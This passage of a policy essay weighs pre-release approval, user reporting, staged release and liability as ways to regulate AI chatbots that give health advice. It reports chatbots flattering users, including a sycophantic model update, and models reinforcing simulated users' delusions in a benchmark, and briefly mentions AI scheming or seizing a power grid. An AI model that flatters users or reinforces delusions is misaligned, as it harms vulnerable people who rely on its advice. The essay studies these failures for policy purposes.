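Here p₁ is the rate without the chatbot (0.001) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.0011). The gap between the groups must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group. There would be about 1,645 admissions in the group without the chatbot and about 1,810 in the group with it. Chance alone would typically move this gap of 165 by about 59.

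| Outcome without the chatbot | Rise | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 23,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 6.4 million |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 15,000 |

Drug approval trials enroll far fewer than 1.6 million people. A trial with 3,000 people in each group would, on average, have 3 admissions in one group and 3.3 in the other. A regulator who made AI companies rule out a harm this small would hold them to a standard that no drug has met.

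A chatbot company could run the larger trial. The two groups would make up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The trial would take a year, which is longer than some models last, but a trial with more people could be shorter. A nine-week trial, which is as long as GPT-5.3 Instant was ChatGPT's default model, would need about 9.5 million people in each group.

Counting the admissions would be harder than finding the users, because OpenAI doesn't know who goes to hospital. It would have to survey people or link their accounts to medical records. Denmark has unusually good national records, but the one-year trial would need more than half of its roughly 6 million inhabitants.

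Companies routinely give different versions of a product to different users without asking for their consent, as OpenAI did before the April update. People mind more when the stakes seem high. In 2014 many were furious to learn that Facebook had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to see whether this changed their moods. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls part of this reaction the "A/B illusion", in which people object to a company that compares two policies on its users, but not to one that imposes either policy on everybody without testing it. A company that releases an untested model likewise exposes all its users and learns less. Her argument doesn't justify linking people's conversations to their medical records without permission, but if just 1% of ChatGPT's users agreed to this, OpenAI would have 12 million volunteers to randomise.

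But giving a model to 1.6 million people is releasing it, in the ordinary sense of the word. Tests run entirely before release can't detect a small rise in a rare outcome, but they can detect faults in what the chatbot writes. If 10% of an old model's answers to some kind of question are dangerous and 11% of a new model's are, about 15,000 test conversations with each model would probably reveal the difference, without involving any patients.

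In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should test every model for sycophancy, excessive human-likeness and reinforcement of delusions before release, and publish the results. They describe a 2025 test, Psychosis-bench, that simulates conversations with a user who is becoming deluded. Every model tested reinforced the delusions to some degree. On average, the models intervened to protect the user in only about 40% of the turns that called for it.

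The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 takes a similar approach to generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that the agency thinks the range of possible questions and answers may be too large to test in full and is therefore considering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests that a company might then confirm the results by, for example, running the device on questions that real patients had asked, letting it work silently alongside doctors, or having it talk to people trained to play patients. Lenz considers these methods reasonable but expects trouble over how many cases a company should have to test.

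A good score could be misleading for two reasons. A company can train its model on a test that is reused, so the regulator would need to keep some questions secret and change them often. Good answers also may not lead to good decisions. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone.

The best defense of approval is that a regulator doesn't have to find the harm. Frances Kelsey blocked thalidomide without finding its danger, and the later review of older drugs removed many for lack of proof that they worked. The AI Now Institute emphasizes this point and argues that AI policy has concentrated on safety and neglected whether the products deliver any benefit. Testing for benefit takes far fewer people than testing for harm. A trial like Bean's could detect a rise in correct decisions from 43% to 48% with about 1,550 people in each group.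 Its result would also reflect bad advice, because people misled by the chatbot would lower the score.

But a trial of benefit has to specify the benefit in advance. The FDA and a drug company agree on an endpoint that suits the disease, such as survival or tumour size. No single endpoint suits a product that answers questions about rashes, mortgages and divorce. A good average result could also hide harm to a minority of users, such as people who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

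### What exactly a regulator would approve

Carpenter lists the conditions that have made approval workable in medicine and asks whether AI meets them. He was writing in January 2024 about catastrophes, such as AI taking over a power grid or releasing a biological weapon, so some of his doubts don't apply to advice.

| Condition | Drugs | A popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule that stays the same | A model, its hidden instructions and its tools, all of which the company can change overnight |
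| An identifiable firm | The company that applies for approval | Clear for ChatGPT, less clear for a model that somebody has downloaded and altered |
| Countable harms | Mostly familiar ones, such as liver damage | Mostly familiar ones, but hard to connect with an answer |
| Observable experiments | Companies need permission to test new drugs on people | Companies test new versions on users privately |

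Carpenter's deepest worry is that nobody can list the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, let alone give each a probability. This worry mostly doesn't apply to AI advice, because overdoses, late diagnoses and bad debts are familiar events whose background rates researchers can estimate. The difficulty is showing that the chatbot caused them.

His point about firms applies only partly here. He notes that people can alter an existing model cheaply, which could produce more products than a regulator can track. This is a serious gap in preventing a catastrophe, since one altered copy might be enough to cause it. But the size of a diffuse harm depends on how many people use the product, so an obscure model with 10,000 users can do little. A regulator who supervised the few companies that supply most AI advice would cover most of the exposure.

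The problem of identifying the product applies fully to AI advice. Regulators pool the experiences of thousands of patients, which makes sense only if the patients all took the same drug. Two people who use ChatGPT in the same week may be talking to different versions, and one may be asking about an antidepressant while the other asks about a lease. Drugs also face a second check, because doctors decide whether to prescribe them and insurers decide whether to pay for them, while AI advice goes directly to the public.

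Frequent updates make this worse. A year-long review would have outlasted GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. Requiring approval for every change would also delay fixes. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have rewritten ChatGPT's hidden instructions on the Sunday evening after the April update.

One option is to approve finished applications rather than general-purpose models. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and it calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. But it thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications much better than foundation models (the general models on which companies build products), because nobody knows everything that people will do with a foundation model. The FDA also focuses on the finished product. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the maker of a medical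 device must evaluate the whole device and not just the model inside it. This works well for AI with a specific task. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices by the beginning of 2025. It adds that large language models will need special treatment.

Requiring approval only for applications would leave out most AI advice. If OpenAI had to get approval for its health product but not for ordinary ChatGPT, anybody could ask ordinary ChatGPT the same medical question and get much the same answer. To close this gap, the law would have to require general-purpose chatbots either to refuse medical questions or to get approval too.

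### The price of waiting

Critics of approval emphasise what people would lose while waiting for it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed system could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries overtake America. The Chamber represents companies that make AI models, so it has a stake in the outcome, but it concedes that the rules could be either too strict or too lax.

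Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* makes a more specific case about chatbots designed for mental well-being. Millions of Americans can't find a therapist, and these products are cheap and available all night. Registration with the FDA costs $11,423 a year, not including the paperwork, which is trivial for OpenAI but might matter to a small company. Reason also reports that a chatbot called Therabot cut symptoms of depression by 51%, and that 72% of people using another, Ash, said they felt less lonely.

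Those percentages overstate what is known. The Therabot figure comes from a randomised trial in which people on a waiting list also improved, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the fall. Ash's developers ran their own study, and Reason mentions no comparison group. Still, a company with a good randomised trial already has the most important thing an approval system would require.

The history of Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, supports the critics better. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Woebot once operated in more than 120 countries. It closed while seeking FDA approval, because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it and because it was losing users to newer chatbots whose makers had not sought approval. That loss of users is as much an argument against a half-enforced rule as against a strict one.

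Delaying a new chatbot model also has different effects from delaying a new drug. While a regulator reviews the next model, people keep using the current one, so they lose only the improvement. Suppose people make 100 million health decisions a month with a chatbot's help, and 5% of them are bad. Nine out of ten new models would lower this share to 4.8%, and the tenth would raise it to 6%. Suppose also that a regulator reviews every model for six months and always catches the bad one.

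Delaying one good model for six months allows 1.2 million bad decisions that the model would have prevented (600 million × 0.2%), so delaying nine allows 10.8 million. Stopping the bad model prevents 1 million bad decisions for each month it would have stayed in use. The reviews therefore do more good than harm only if the company would have taken more than 10.8 months to notice and fix the fault. If a review took one month, that figure would fall to 1.8 months.

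On these numbers, a six-month review would be far too slow for a fault like the one in the April update, which lasted days. It might be worthwhile for the milder flattery, which lasted much longer. But this assumes the reviewers would have noticed a fault that most users found pleasant. If they caught only half the bad models, the break-even time would double. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a quick review for known faults, but doubtful for a slow one.

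Withdrawing all the chatbots already in use until their makers had won approval would take something useful away from hundreds of millions of people. Congress faced the same difficulty in 1962 and left older drugs on sale while experts reviewed them.

### Free speech and a licence to advise

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard, think American law already lets the FDA treat health chatbots as medical devices. Their best argument is that if OpenAI really did not intend people to use its health product for diagnosis, it could build the product to decline such requests, so the lack of any restriction is evidence that it does intend this use. They also distinguish the product from WebMD, which shows everyone the same page. The chatbot applies medical knowledge to a user's own records, so its answer looks like a doctor's opinion. People who can't afford a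 doctor have the most reason to believe a reassuring answer.

Reason replies, in effect, that a well-being app supports users rather than treating them. It offers breathing exercises and ways to reframe a worry, but does not assess the user or claim to cure anything. The FDA already regulates Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps whose makers offer them as treatments. If every comforting conversation counted as medicine, it would be hard to say where medicine stopped. Both sides could be right, since Reason is defending specialised well-being apps and Martin and Peile are criticising a product that interprets test results. They disagree more fundamentally about whether a company's own description of its product should decide if it counts as medicine.

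The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not address whether the agency would need new legal authority. Mark and Scher (2025) believe in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law to create a licensing system for AI models in general, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies find major new powers in old statutes.

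A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they speak. Nobody needs a licence to publish a home medical guide, for example, even a poor one. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that what a chatbot writes is speech, not conduct, and that a country where officials decide what AI may say would be worse off than one that tolerates bad answers. Protecting chatbot output doesn't require giving rights to a machine, because the Supreme Court protects listeners as well as speakers. In 1976 it struck down a Virginia law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices, partly because customers had an interest in knowing them.

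Mark and Scher are more hopeful about licensing. They expect courts to give AI-generated text some protection but still allow a licensing system with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. That burden would remove the central feature of drug approval, because doubts about a chatbot would count against the regulator instead of the company.

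A licensing system does not need those safeguards if it is content-neutral, meaning it applies regardless of what is said. Mark and Scher think some safety tests might qualify because they target dangerous conduct by a model, such as scheming or seeking power. This part of their argument concerns dangerous AI and does not transfer to advice, because nobody can test medical advice without judging its content. A court would then probably require the government to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. Saving lives is a compelling interest, but the government would need evidence that AI advice causes deaths, and there is very little so far.

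Supporters of approval can point out that states license doctors, even though much of a doctor's work is talking. Courts have sometimes treated personal advice differently from published advice. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Christopher Lowe keep publishing an investment newsletter after he lost his registration as an adviser, because the newsletter gave every reader the same advice. The Court was interpreting a statute, though with free speech in mind. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a registration rule for the sellers of a trading program, who had told customers to follow its buy and sell signals mechanically. Neither case settles the question for chatbots, because their answers are as personal as a doctor's but users can argue with them and ignore them.

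At a discussion on Capitol Hill in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do when they build a chatbot is expressive and some is not (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). Courts have not yet settled the question. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. For now, the fifth premise is weakest in the United States, where most of the large AI companies are. The European Union can already restrict the sale of general-purpose models.

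### Reports from doctors and users

Most alternatives to approval would let some faults reach the public but are designed to detect them sooner. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of mental harm linked to AI. They observe that clinicians see the patients, companies have the conversations, and regulators have the legal powers but lack the information to act. They want clinicians to take a "technological history" from patients with new psychosis or mania, asking which chatbot they use, for how long, whether they use it at night, and whether it has influenced any important decisions. Doctors who routinely ask these questions will recognise cases that would otherwise go unreported.

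A Yellow Card scheme for AI would not delay releases, and it could cope with frequent updates if each report recorded the version and date. It would also inherit the weaknesses of the original scheme, so it would be good at detecting delusions but bad at detecting a 10% increase in late diagnoses.

Dai and colleagues propose pooling reports from anyone an AI system affects. Their scheme differs from existing incident databases in two ways. Each report concerns a particular system, such as ChatGPT, and may include the conversation. Whoever runs the scheme also decides in advance what pattern of reports will lead to action, such as restoring an earlier model. The AI company, a hospital that uses the product, or an outside body could run it. To show what ordinary users' accounts can reveal, Dai and colleagues cite a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about using it for therapy, companionship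 or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Researchers could have seen this growth almost as it happened, but they could not have worked out how common such use was.

Transcripts would make these reports more informative than most reports about drugs, and the company knows how many people use each version. But users can report only the problems they recognise, and someone whom a chatbot has flattered into ending a friendship may well think the advice was excellent.

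In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) combine adverse event reporting with outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and rules on what companies must publish. They think existing regulators could often act on adverse event reports without new powers. Carpenter would also consider starting with registration and reporting, partly because a government could learn from them whether stricter rules were feasible.

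### Staged release and agreed changes

A company could release each model to a random 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and extend the release only if nothing had gone wrong. With 12 million users in the first stage, the company could detect quite small changes in what the chatbot writes. If some users volunteered to share their records, it could also detect quite small changes in what happens to them. This is the only alternative that could measure a diffuse harm directly, and it would take weeks rather than months.

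The FDA is considering a related bargain for medical devices, in which it would accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this before but has been reluctant to follow through. Its reluctance is understandable. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies and five years later had fulfilled 26 of those promises. A regulator could avoid this by not letting a company start the next stage until it had reported on the last one.

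Another proposal would handle updates through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker of a device describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might promise to release an update only if it gave no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, which by the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1 in 1,000. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) places such plans in a range of options, from one where the maker would only document a change in its own records to one where it would need the FDA's permission first.

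These plans answer much of the objection that a chatbot is never the same product for long, but they protect people only against faults that somebody thought to test for. A plan for GPT-4o with no test for sycophancy would have let the April update through. The plans also work badly for a small company that builds a health app on OpenAI's model, since OpenAI decides when the model changes. The FDA has suggested that model developers could file confidential information about their models for it to consult. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that filing would not mean the FDA had authorised the model, and the app's maker would still have to show that the app was safe.

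### Liability, licences and food supplements

Liability avoids the need to predict harms or define the product in advance. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit against OpenAI to show other claimants how to sue and legislators which alleged faults they might prohibit, whether or not the state wins. The threat of damages may also make companies more careful. But a person who sues over an injury must connect it with a particular answer from the AI, so companies would pay nothing for most diffuse harm. Liability can be combined with approval, as it is for American drug companies.

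Professional licensing is a closer match for a product that can answer anything. A state licenses a doctor once and does not approve each piece of advice. The FDA's discussion paper borrows from this model, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Lenz lists the features it might copy: training, an examination, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting. The amount of scrutiny would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a mistake would be.

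The comparison with licensing doctors is weakest at the examination. Examiners can assume that a medical student who passes can usually also tell when a frightened patient is leaving something out, but they can't assume this of a chatbot. Scale matters too, because a bad doctor may harm hundreds of patients before a medical board intervenes, while a fault in one model affects everyone who asks the same kind of question.

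Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and read more than 100 policy documents to find out how designers of well-being chatbots should understand their responsibilities. In their comparisons, a chatbot's maker may promise specific relief, like the seller of an over-the-counter drug, or promise little, like the seller of a food supplement. The maker may also take responsibility for delivering something that works, like a primary care provider, or simply lead the exercise, like a yoga instructor. The experts thought the primary care provider was the more responsible model. They disagreed about whether a supplement-like product, with small promised benefits and small risks, was acceptable.

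Under American law, companies have not needed approval to sell dietary supplements since 1994, and the FDA has to show that a supplement is unsafe before it can remove it from sale. Labels that make certain health claims must state that the FDA has not evaluated those claims. Since 2007, companies have also had to pass on reports of serious adverse events to the FDA. AI advice is already treated much like supplements, except that American chatbot companies have no comparable reporting duty.

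| | Would it find a diffuse harm? | Can it cope with frequent updates? | Delay to useful updates | Free-speech risk in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every model | Only through faults that tests cover | Poorly | Months | High |
| Yellow Card for AI | Rarely | Yes, if reports name the version | None | Low |
| Pooled user reports | Only if users notice a problem | Yes | None | Low |
| Randomised staged release | Yes, if researchers can link outcomes | Yes | Weeks | Low if voluntary |
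| Agreed change plans | Only through faults that tests cover | Yes | Little, once approved | High if compulsory |
| Liability | Rarely | Yes | None directly | Unsettled |
| Professional licensing | Only through faults that tests cover | Fairly well, with reassessment | Mostly before the first licence | High |
| Supplement rules | Rarely | Yes | None | Fairly low |

A government could combine several of these. It might let companies update their chatbots freely within an agreed plan, require each large update to begin with a random sample of users, and collect reports from doctors throughout. The first two would still raise the free-speech problem if they were compulsory, though less acutely than a ban on release, because people could still ask the previous model anything.
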